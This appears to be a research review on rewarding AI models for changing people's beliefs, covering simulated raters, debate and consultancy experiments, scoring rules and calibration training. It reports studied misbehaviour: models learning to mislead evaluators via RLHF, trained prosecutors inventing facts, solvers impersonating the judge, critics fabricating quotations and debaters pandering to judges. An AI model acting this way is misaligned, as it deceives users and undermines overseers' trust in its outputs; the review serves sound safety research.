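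El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people, which Wei and colleagues did not do. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred it at nearly the same rate, 55.9%, so on this task it predicted people's overall preference well.

Most of that gain must have come from changes in the writing other than misrepresentation, which rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would have raised the trained model's win rate by only about 0.3 points. In this setting, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, dishonesty looks more like a by-product of training than the source of its success.

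### An earlier warning, and the doubts about it

Before these experiments, the standard evidence that training can make AI more convincing without making it more correct was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. They then paid people to judge whether the results were correct, giving them 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

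After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but hardly any more of it was correct. When a model was wrong about a passage, evaluators accepted its answer 41% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. With a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes instead, the figure rose from 47% to 70%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later weakened this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In the longer version of their critique, they acknowledge that this re-test was not comprehensive, and point out that standard training uses feedback from hired annotators, who may reward different things from ordinary users.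 The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to what normal training does. If the bugs made the reward easier to exploit, the paid evaluators' judgements may still show that a model that learns to exploit an automatic reward can also end up misleading people.

The original study also shows why payment rules matter. Evaluators of programs stated how confident they were in their verdict, and earned $9 if they said they were certain and were right, $4 if they said 75% and were right, and $2 if they said they were unsure. A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence. Someone with a probability c of being right would earn an average of 1 + 8c dollars by claiming certainty and 2 + 2c by claiming 75% confidence, so claiming certainty pays more whenever c is above one in six. Even someone who was guessing would have earned most by claiming to be certain, so the stated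 confidence can't serve as a credence. Wen and colleagues knew this wasn't a proper scoring rule, and chose it to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure".

### How far a simulated rater can replace people

El and Zou's simulated shoppers agreed closely with real ones. Other simulated raters don't behave much like people, and their faults often go unnoticed until someone tests the raters.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* with a persuader designed to give no arguments. On each of four turns, it wrote only that the proposition was true or that it was false. The stated belief of an ordinary language model playing the rater moved an average of 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale in response to this repetition than in response to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship,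 repetition moved the rater's stated belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03.

When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, five of them recent commercial or open models, the useless one came second with this rater. It came first with another simulated rater, which had a description of how beliefs about the topic were connected, and last with a third kind, which kept explicit probabilities for those beliefs and updated them by a fixed rule. A developer who trained a model on either of the first two raters would in effect reward it for repeating itself. Wei and colleagues found that belief coercion went along with larger shifts, which suggests that their juror may have had the same weakness, since "the probability of guilt is over 90%" is also an assertion without evidence.

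Ordinary simulated raters can also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. One rater's belief that felons should regain the right to vote rose from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued for the idea. When the same rater started at 0.99, GPT-5's arguments against the idea had no effect. A reward from this rater would depend heavily on which side the developer assigned.

Real people's beliefs changed less uniformly than those of Wei and colleagues' supposedly stubborn simulated juror, which ended up nearly certain in almost every game. Moore and colleagues tracked the beliefs of 84 participants through a conversation with GPT-5. About half hardly moved, by 4 points on average. The others moved by 44, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The topics were different, and people may hold opinions about social media more firmly than views about a stranger's trial. But if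 a simulated rater always gives in eventually, it rewards persistence in a way that many people would not.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 73% of tests after another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it with information, compared with 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models' behavior differed much less, with shifts of 43% for GPT-5 and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4. So a rater that keeps its stated opinion may still act almost as if it had been persuaded. The questions were about moral dilemmas and safety, and the pattern could be different for factual questions.

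Simulated raters that start with the right answer don't necessarily keep it either, as the title of Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues' *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026) indicates. The more easily a rater gives up right answers, the more reward an AI can get by misleading it, and the harder it is to find questions on which telling the truth gets more reward.

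One way to improve matters is to choose the rater's faults deliberately. Cheng, Shen and colleagues told language models to update by equations from psychology and economics. One of these, named after the economist David Grether, works with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A Bayesian rater has α = β = 1. A rater with β above 1 overreacts to the evidence. The ironwork report has a strength of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the rater it moved from 0.5 to 0.8 has a β of about 3.4.

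If α is below 1, the rater gives too little weight to her prior belief. Suppose she starts at 0.1, as the sceptical juror does, with an α of 0.5. A message containing no evidence then moves her odds from 1/9 to 1/3, which is a belief of 0.25. If she updates the same way on two more such messages, her belief reaches 0.43, and an AI with a directional reward has earned 0.33 without giving any evidence.

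Cheng, Shen and colleagues found that large models could follow such equations from written instructions, while small ones needed training. Small prosecutors trained against a mixture of raters produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian raters. This improvement in persuasion could come from learning to exploit the raters' biases, so a developer who cares about accuracy would want to know whether the extra belief change was toward the truth.

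It's also easy to overrate a simulated rater because its replies look sensible. Cheng and You had 45 people read transcripts of their simulated rater's decisions, and the readers generally judged that it updated in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Their judgments don't show that they would have updated the same way themselves. Moore and colleagues compared their three simulated raters' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions. The raters had average errors of between 0.143 and 0.145, while predicting one person's beliefs from another's gave an error of 0.151. By this measure, even the rater that changed its beliefs in response to repetition alone was about as accurate as using another person.

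The likely reason is that the comparison used ordinary arguments, whereas an AI in training tries many variations and the reward steers it towards whatever the rater handles worst. Before training on a simulated rater, a developer should measure how far the rater's reported belief shifts in response to repetition, an empty message and invented evidence. It would also make sense to show people samples of the model's latest arguments during training, because early agreement between people and the simulated rater is weak evidence that they will agree about arguments the model learns to make later.

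## Adding an opponent: evidence from debate experiments

A developer can test raters for weaknesses before training, but an AI that gets more reward by exploiting these weaknesses may still find some that the tests missed. The developer can also train a second AI that is rewarded for pointing out what the first one got wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs argue in front of a judge (the usual word for the rater in this research) and whatever one wins, the other loses.

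### Paying two AIs to pull in opposite directions

Irving and colleagues give an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, recommends Alaska, and another, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped at Alice's objection, the judge would have rejected Bali for a bad reason. Their central claim is that in this kind of debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, an AI that expects an opponent does best to start with an answer that can survive objections.

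Irving and colleagues' basic version of debate rewards only winning. To reward belief change instead, let p be the judge's credence in Alice's answer before the debate and q the judge's credence in it afterwards. Alice earns q − p and Bob earns p − q, so each is rewarded for moving the judge's credence in their favor, and the two rewards add up to zero. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater who is losing a win-or-lose game will gamble on a misleading argument, and a graded reward makes that gamble less attractive.

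The reward has to depend on the direction of the judge's belief change. If both AIs earned the unsigned change |q − p|, or its square, Bob would gain as much as Alice from a misleading argument that changed the judge's belief a lot, and he would have no reason to expose it.

An opponent can also cancel out rhetoric. The stirring report about the bridge's ironwork moved a rater from 0.5 to 0.8, which multiplied her odds by 4, although the evidence justified multiplying them by only 1.5. Rhetoric supplied the remaining factor of about 2.7. If an opponent answers with equally stirring prose and no evidence, the rater's odds fall by the same factor and she ends at 0.6, the probability the evidence justifies. But if the first AI gave the plain report and its opponent still used rhetoric, she would end at 0.36. Both AIs therefore still earn more by using rhetoric, and it cancels out only if they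 are equally good at it.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a lone speaker argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case for ordinary human feedback. A consultant rewarded for directional change in the judge's belief keeps any reward it gains from a misleading argument, because no opponent argues the judge back.

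Debate favors honesty if judges who hear both sides move towards the truth on average, because an AI that can choose its side then earns more by choosing the true one. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, which is a good reason to fix each side's claim before the debate starts.

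### From written arguments to live debates

The first experiments with people were discouraging. They used multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, supporting each argument with quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to look at this material and the full story. On the largest group of questions, adding the arguments to the quotations did not help. Judges got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments.

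The two arguments didn't respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added written counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% of the time without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who saw only the speakers' arguments and short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The speakers were mostly members of New York University's debate team. In 91% of debates, the judges' starting credence was between 45% and 55%. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

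The experiment also recorded judges' credences, and consultancy looks worse by this measure than by accuracy. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final credence in the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer three times out of four, but confident mistakes and long conversations lowered their scores so much that, on average, they would have scored higher by ignoring the consultant.

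Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. Developers shouldn't copy this rule for training, because the two scores don't add up to a constant. They total −2 if the judge ends at 50% and about −3.5 if she ends at 90%, so two copies of one model would have a joint incentive to leave her undecided.

### More persuasive speakers

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the speakers. It argued less well than the students and repeated many of its quotations. Judges were more accurate with student speakers than with GPT-4 in debates (84% versus 78%), but less accurate in consultancies (74% versus 80%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern suggested that persuasive skill helps judges when there is an opponent and harms them when there isn't.

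Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by optimising models for persuasion. A model wrote up to 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge, without knowing which answer was right. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to select persuasive replies on political issues.

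When the judge was a model, selecting more persuasive consultants lowered its accuracy, because selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped models more when they defended the right answer, and accuracy rose. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the scale used in chess, where, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. Model judges' 76% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 points between a model's ratings when defending right and wrong answers.

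People did better than model judges but showed the same ordering.

| Experiment with human judges | Access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | All of it, for 90 seconds | 73.3% | – | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
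| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The "no arguments" figures in the first two rows include quotations. Debate looks far more useful when judges can't look anything up, but part of its gain over no arguments comes from the information the speakers supply. Comparing debate with consultancy is fairer, because consultants supply information too.

The verified quotations probably matter a great deal, because the judge would notice if a debater with a wrong answer invented a passage. Khan and colleagues warn that without verification, the debater could make up another version of the story in which its answer was correct. The trained prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' courtroom did something similar when arguing before a juror who couldn't check the evidence.

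### Judges who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their subject because people have strong opinions about it, as they don't about an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones, and had them judge specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

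Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They answered again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, all of which cited sources. Each format had 448 sessions. The last column below shows the share of changes that were towards the truth. It is calculated from the other two columns as (c + g) / (2c), where c is the share of judges who changed their answer and g is the gain in accuracy.

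| Judges and format | Accuracy before → after | Changed their answer | Changes that were towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 24.1% | 64% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 38.3% | 40% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% → 69.0% | 28.2% | 62% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% → 64.3% | 34.8% | 57% |

Judges changed their answers more often after consultancy than after debate, but ended up less accurate. The percentages work out to 164 changed answers after consultancies and 117 after debates, so a developer who rewarded each change would have given consultants 40% more reward. Adding an opponent roughly halved the changes away from the truth, from 85 to 43, but barely reduced the changes towards it, from 79 to 74.

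An AI consultant rewarded for directional change would have earned slightly more by defending false answers than true ones. Judges' agreement with the consultant rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right, a gain of 22 points, and from 39% to 63% when the consultant was wrong, a gain of 23 or 24 points. In debates, the true side gained 6.9 points and the false side lost 6.9.

Consultants who contradicted the judge changed her answer 75% of the time when they were right and 51% of the time when they were wrong. But 61% of judges' first answers were already correct, and by the earlier formula, deception yields more reward than honesty once that share exceeds roughly 60%.

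Judges' confidence followed the same pattern. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

It is less certain that debate helped one group of judges more than the other. Judges with mainstream views were clearly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points, while the gap for sceptical judges was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A direct test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). Both groups started with almost the same accuracy, so general scepticism about COVID-19 evidently didn't cause many extra mistakes on these narrow claims. It's hard to explain why consultants misled the mainstream group so much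 more.

Debate may be worse than consultancy at correcting people who are confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, 33.3% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also be that hearing both sides gives confident judges more arguments for the view they already hold. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with models as judges.

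A newer study partly supports these results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, and made sure that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged one exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the consultancy still made people more confident.

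The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final lead of 9 points could also be due to chance, given groups of 80 or 90 people. Carro and colleagues' result is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it does so better than consultancy.

### Models as judges

In training, models would usually do the judging, and they are less reliable judges than people. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested model judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate improved on consultancy by less than it had in the story experiments, and it often did little better than having the judge answer directly.

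*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when adding a critic helps the judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before training, a developer could easily measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

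Carro and colleagues found a worse problem when they gave model judges starting beliefs, as a developer might to simulate a varied group of raters. After a debate, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true general belief, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with a false one. Debate moved both groups further toward the beliefs they started with. Some other models became more accurate despite starting with false beliefs, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved the most, only went from 3.5% to 20.2%.

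Judges may not need much back-and-forth between debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters learned by arguing against copies of themselves. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after one consultancy, 82.5% after a debate, and 82.2% after reading two separate consultancies for opposite answers. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 65.7% and 62.0%. Two separate consultancies thus provided nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultancy on the easier questions, and more than half of it on the harder ones. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer with a small budget could start with one argument for each side.

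### What happens when debaters train for the reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied how training changes debaters over time. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, a critic received the remaining share as its reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

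Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or commented on the verdict. With a critic, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. In practice, the steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

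The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy, although the solver too started using capital letters and accusations. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was still rewarded for rejected solutions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

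The judge in this experiment voted on answers instead of reporting a credence, but the incentive is close to that of a reward for directional change. The subject was mathematics, where a weak judge can check at least some steps. A judge of historical or medical claims would often have nothing comparable to check.

### What an opponent doesn't fix

The order of speaking can affect the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier NeurIPS workshop paper from Carro's group, found that judges favored whichever debater spoke second. Suppose speaking second raises the judge's credence in a debater's answer by 0.1, and the better argument should raise it by 0.05. The debater with the better argument then loses 0.05 when speaking first and gains 0.15 when speaking second. Averaging the two orders gives the right reward, 0.05, but each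 order needs a different judge. Debaters can also write at the same time, as Khan's and Carro's did.

Debaters may also adapt to the judge. In the workshop paper, models chose which side of a subjective question to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with theirs. They tended to choose the judge's side, even though they were more persuasive when defending their original position. If both debaters do this, they argue for what the judge already thinks, and neither argues against it.

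Assigning the debaters' sides prevents this. When Rahman and colleagues did so with model judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs, accuracy was no lower if the debaters knew the judge's background (78.5%) than if they didn't (77.3%).

False arguments that take a long time to refute are harder to deal with. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. In theory the debaters can narrow it down to one step that she can check, but a person may lose track, and some arguments rest on many weak pieces of evidence that don't separate neatly. Word limits make this worse. Kenton and colleagues needed the limits to stop the critic from winning by sheer length, but acknowledge that they also prevent it from explaining subtle errors. As a partial safeguard, a developer could record the judge's credence after every statement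 and leave out of the reward any debate in which each new statement still swings her to the other side at the end, which Irving and colleagues regard as a failure.

Sometimes both sides are wrong. If one AI argues that the bridge opened in 1894 and the other that it opened in 1907, neither has an obvious reason to mention that it opened in 1901. Faulty questions played a part in 13% of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates. Adding "neither" as an option helps only with the right reward. Suppose the judge's credence is 0.2 in a debater's own answer, 0.7 in its opponent's and 0.1 in neither. If the debater's reward is the judge's credence in its own answer, exposing both errors would lower that reward by 0.2. If its reward is the difference between her credences in the two answers, exposing both errors would raise it from −0.5 to about zero. The debater would then have an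 incentive to claim "neither" whenever it was losing, so it should have to defend that claim against its opponent. Irving and colleagues argue the same for admissions of ignorance.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that noise in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate damage to learning from debate, and that cooperating agents can sometimes teach more than opposing ones.

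### When to pay for movement under opposition

If the only aim is to inform the reader, adding an opponent doesn't always help. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant who argued for the true answer, 37% after one who argued for a false answer, and 70% after a debate. If they had reacted the same way to a lone AI, one that defended the true answer more than about 70% of the time would have left them more accurate than debate did. Many AI systems are that reliable on ordinary questions.

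Consultants who were right earned nearly the same directional reward in that experiment as those who were wrong, so the reward would not have kept an AI above 70% during training. In debates, the true side did better. A developer who wants to train on belief change without an answer key therefore has a good reason to add an opponent, even if the finished system will talk to users alone.

The evidence that debate helps a judge is strongest when the debaters know something she doesn't and can show her proof she can trust, such as a verified quotation. If she can check the answer herself, she may do just as well without debaters. The opponents should also be equally capable and keep learning together. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

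If the judge can't check anything either side tells her, adding an opponent gives her a second set of claims she can't check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that models arguing alone were equally persuasive whether they argued for something true or false when people had little confidence in their own answer. An opponent helps the judge only if the true side is easier to defend for a reason that doesn't depend on her checking claims, such as being easier to keep consistent under attack. Otherwise, her change of mind mostly measures which AI is better at arguing.

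## Tying the reward to truth and testing for rhetoric

A rater who can't check either debater's claims needs facts from outside the conversation, but only on some questions. A developer who knows the right answers to some questions can reward accuracy on those and use them to find out what the reward on the other questions favors.

### Mixing in questions with answers

The most direct safeguard is to include questions whose answers the developer has or will soon have, and to reward accuracy gain on them. These questions must look like the rest, or the AI can learn to be careful on them and persuasive on the others.

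A handful of checked questions isn't enough. Suppose the developer rewards squared change on unchecked questions, and the AI can write either the plain report on the bridge's ironwork or the stirring one. The stirring report earns 0.09 on an unchecked question and loses 0.03 on average on a checked one. The plain report averages 0.01 on both. If the developer checks a share s of the questions, rhetoric stops paying only when

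0.09(1 − s) − 0.03s < 0.01

which means that s has to be above two-thirds. A developer who can check only one question in ten would have to give each checked question more than 18 times the weight of an unchecked one. The alternative is to reward only the checked questions and hope that good habits carry over to the rest.

Forecasts are a good source of questions whose answers can be checked. Nobody knows today whether a bill will pass next month, so the AI can't have memorised the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a model trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news stories and rewarded for accuracy and a good Brier score. The model hasn't been tested at betting real money or competing in expert tournaments.

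A reward tied to the truth is delayed and depends partly on luck. The plain ironwork report's average gain of 0.01 is small compared with the difference in gain between a true claim and a false one, so it takes nearly 400 such questions for that average to reach twice its standard error.

### Paying for each improvement

When several AIs write to the same rater, the developer also has to divide the reward between them. Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solved this problem for human forecasters with the market scoring rule. There is always one current forecast, which anyone may replace. Once the answer is known, each contributor receives

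payment = score of the new forecast − score of the forecast it replaced

Suppose one forecaster raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.7, and a second then raises it to 0.9. If each is rewarded for improving the Brier score, the first gains 0.16 and the second 0.08 if the claim is true. If it is false, they lose 0.24 and 0.32. In both cases, the total equals what one forecaster would have received for moving directly from 0.5 to 0.9.

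*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that this holds for any number of contributions, because the intermediate scores cancel. They cancel in the same way when a developer adds up accuracy gain over a conversation. Splitting a contribution into ten pieces therefore earns nothing extra, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that the sponsor never pays for the same information twice. With a starting forecast of 0.5, the sponsor pays at most 0.25 in total, however many people take part.

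Contributors can't change the forecast they replace, so they do best by stating what they believe. Similarly, an AI that writes to a rater does best by bringing her to its own level of confidence. The rule also rewards corrections. If one AI's rhetoric moves her from 0.5 to 0.8 when the evidence warrants 0.6, that AI loses 0.03 on average. A second AI that brings her back to 0.6 earns 0.04. Together they earn 0.01, the same as the plain report would have earned by moving her straight to 0.6.

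Hanson assumes that people can eventually verify the answer without much controversy, so the rule still requires questions whose answers can be checked. Contributors may also hold back a clue if it would be worth more after someone else has spoken. A developer can prevent this by setting the order in which the AIs write or by having them write at the same time.

The choice of score also affects training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as training rewards. All of them favor honest forecasts in theory, but some respond most to changes near zero and others to changes near 50%, so what a model learns in a training run of limited length can depend on the rule.

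### Training a model to leave readers well informed

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on how accurate its readers' forecasts were. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and questions from a trivia collection.

1. They turned each question into an open request, such as one for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel.
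2. The model wrote several paragraphs per request. A stronger model merged them into one, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and the small model learned to imitate the result.
3. In reinforcement learning, a simulated reader took each new paragraph, listed the possible answers to the original question and gave each a probability.
4. The reward was the logarithm of the probability on the right answer.

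This is the logarithmic form of accuracy gain with the starting credence left out.

The main test used human readers, who were told to ignore anything they already knew. Band and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right. With a version of the model trained only to be factually correct, readers were right 59.6% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.404, which is what one would expect if they were certain every time. With the new model, they were right about as often (60.1%), but the error was only 0.116, so they had a much better idea of when to doubt what they had read.

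Most of this improvement came before any reinforcement learning, when imitating the merged paragraphs brought the error down to 0.163. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. Models tend to state the same few confidence levels, and reinforcement learning can't reward levels that the model never tries. In that study, teaching models a wider range first improved calibration under all five training methods, across 16 benchmarks, without making answers less accurate.

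Correcting the AI's stated confidence may be simpler. If claims that an AI calls 90% likely are right 70% of the time, the developer can relabel them as 70% likely. The survey of forecasting agents recommends comparing any trained model with a simple correction of this kind. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does something similar for confidence expressed in words. It uses 30% of each dataset to learn how confidence relates to correctness, then rewrites the answers to match. But relabeling can't add a missing fact or remove a misleading one.

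### Tone as a signal of confidence

An answer's tone and detail also convey confidence. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to use these cues honestly. A model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each response. The researchers removed the answer itself from the response, so the listener had to judge mostly by how sure the writer sounded.

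Training then most favored right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. Right answers that it rejected ranked lower, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked lowest.

In a small test with five people as judges, the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17, out of nearly 80 in each condition, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed (31 and 30). The trained model hedged more and sometimes admitted that it didn't know. When it was right it could be brusque, and it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its explanation for dating that attack to December.

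That reply contains no evidence, so it counts as rhetoric here. It helps readers because training linked the confident tone to correct answers. When the model is confident but wrong, the same tone would do more harm than a flat one, so it is important to know whether the link holds on questions outside the training set.

### Whether good habits carry over

Band and colleagues tested their model on subjects it wasn't trained on. The table gives calibration errors measured with a simulated reader, except for the biographies, where an automated fact-checker compared each claim with the confidence the model expressed in it.

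| Questions | Accuracy with the new model | Error after training for factual correctness | Error after training on readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy questions | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.088 |
| Science exams | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The benefit partly carried over. Training on readers' forecasts cut the error by about 70% on trivia and by about half on the last three subjects. The biomedical result is still poor. If the remaining error was all overconfidence, the reader would have been about 73% sure on average but right only 39% of the time.

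Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a similar improvement on questions about common misconceptions. Their model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. A model trained only to be correct scored 0.39 for truthfulness.

All these tests used questions with known answers, because nobody can score the others. There is some reason to hope the training carries over to questions without known answers, since admitting doubt is a habit that applies to any subject. But its value depends on how well the model can judge what it knows, and that judgment seems to get worse on harder subjects. Bad habits carry over too, and the mock prosecutors began inventing facts in tasks they hadn't trained on.

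The other danger is that the AI learns to recognize checked questions, which tend to be short and about settled facts. A developer can test for this by asking another model to sort a mix of checked and unchecked questions. If that model does much better than chance, the AI in training could probably do the same. It also helps to hold back a whole subject, preferably one that only experts can check, and use the AI's results there as a rough guide to how it behaves where nobody can check.

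### Assigning the true or false side at random

Good scores on checked questions don't reveal whether an AI persuades people with evidence or with rhetoric, because both work when the AI argues for the truth. To separate them, the developer can run a two-sided audit:

1. Choose claims with known answers on which raters start near 50%, with as many true claims as false ones.
2. For each rater, flip a coin to decide whether the AI argues for the right answer or the wrong one.
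3. Measure how far raters move towards the assigned side.
4. Repeat with fresh raters as training continues.

Rhetoric should work about equally well for the true and false sides of a question, but good evidence should be easier to find for the true side. The difference between how far arguments for each side shift people's reported beliefs is therefore a rough measure of how much of the persuasion depends on the truth.

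Here is an invented example. The last row assumes that every rater starts at 50% and moves by the average amount.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards true claims | 14 points | 20 points |
| Movement towards false claims | 10 points | 19 points |
| Average reward | 12 points | 19.5 points |
| Part that tracks the truth (true minus false) | 4 points | 1 point |
| Average accuracy gain (Brier) | +0.005 | −0.033 |

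Training raised the AI's average reward by over 60%, but nearly all of its new persuasive power works just as well for falsehoods. Before training, raters who heard the AI argue a randomly chosen side ended up very slightly more accurate than they began. After training, they ended up less accurate, even though they still moved a little further towards true claims than false ones.

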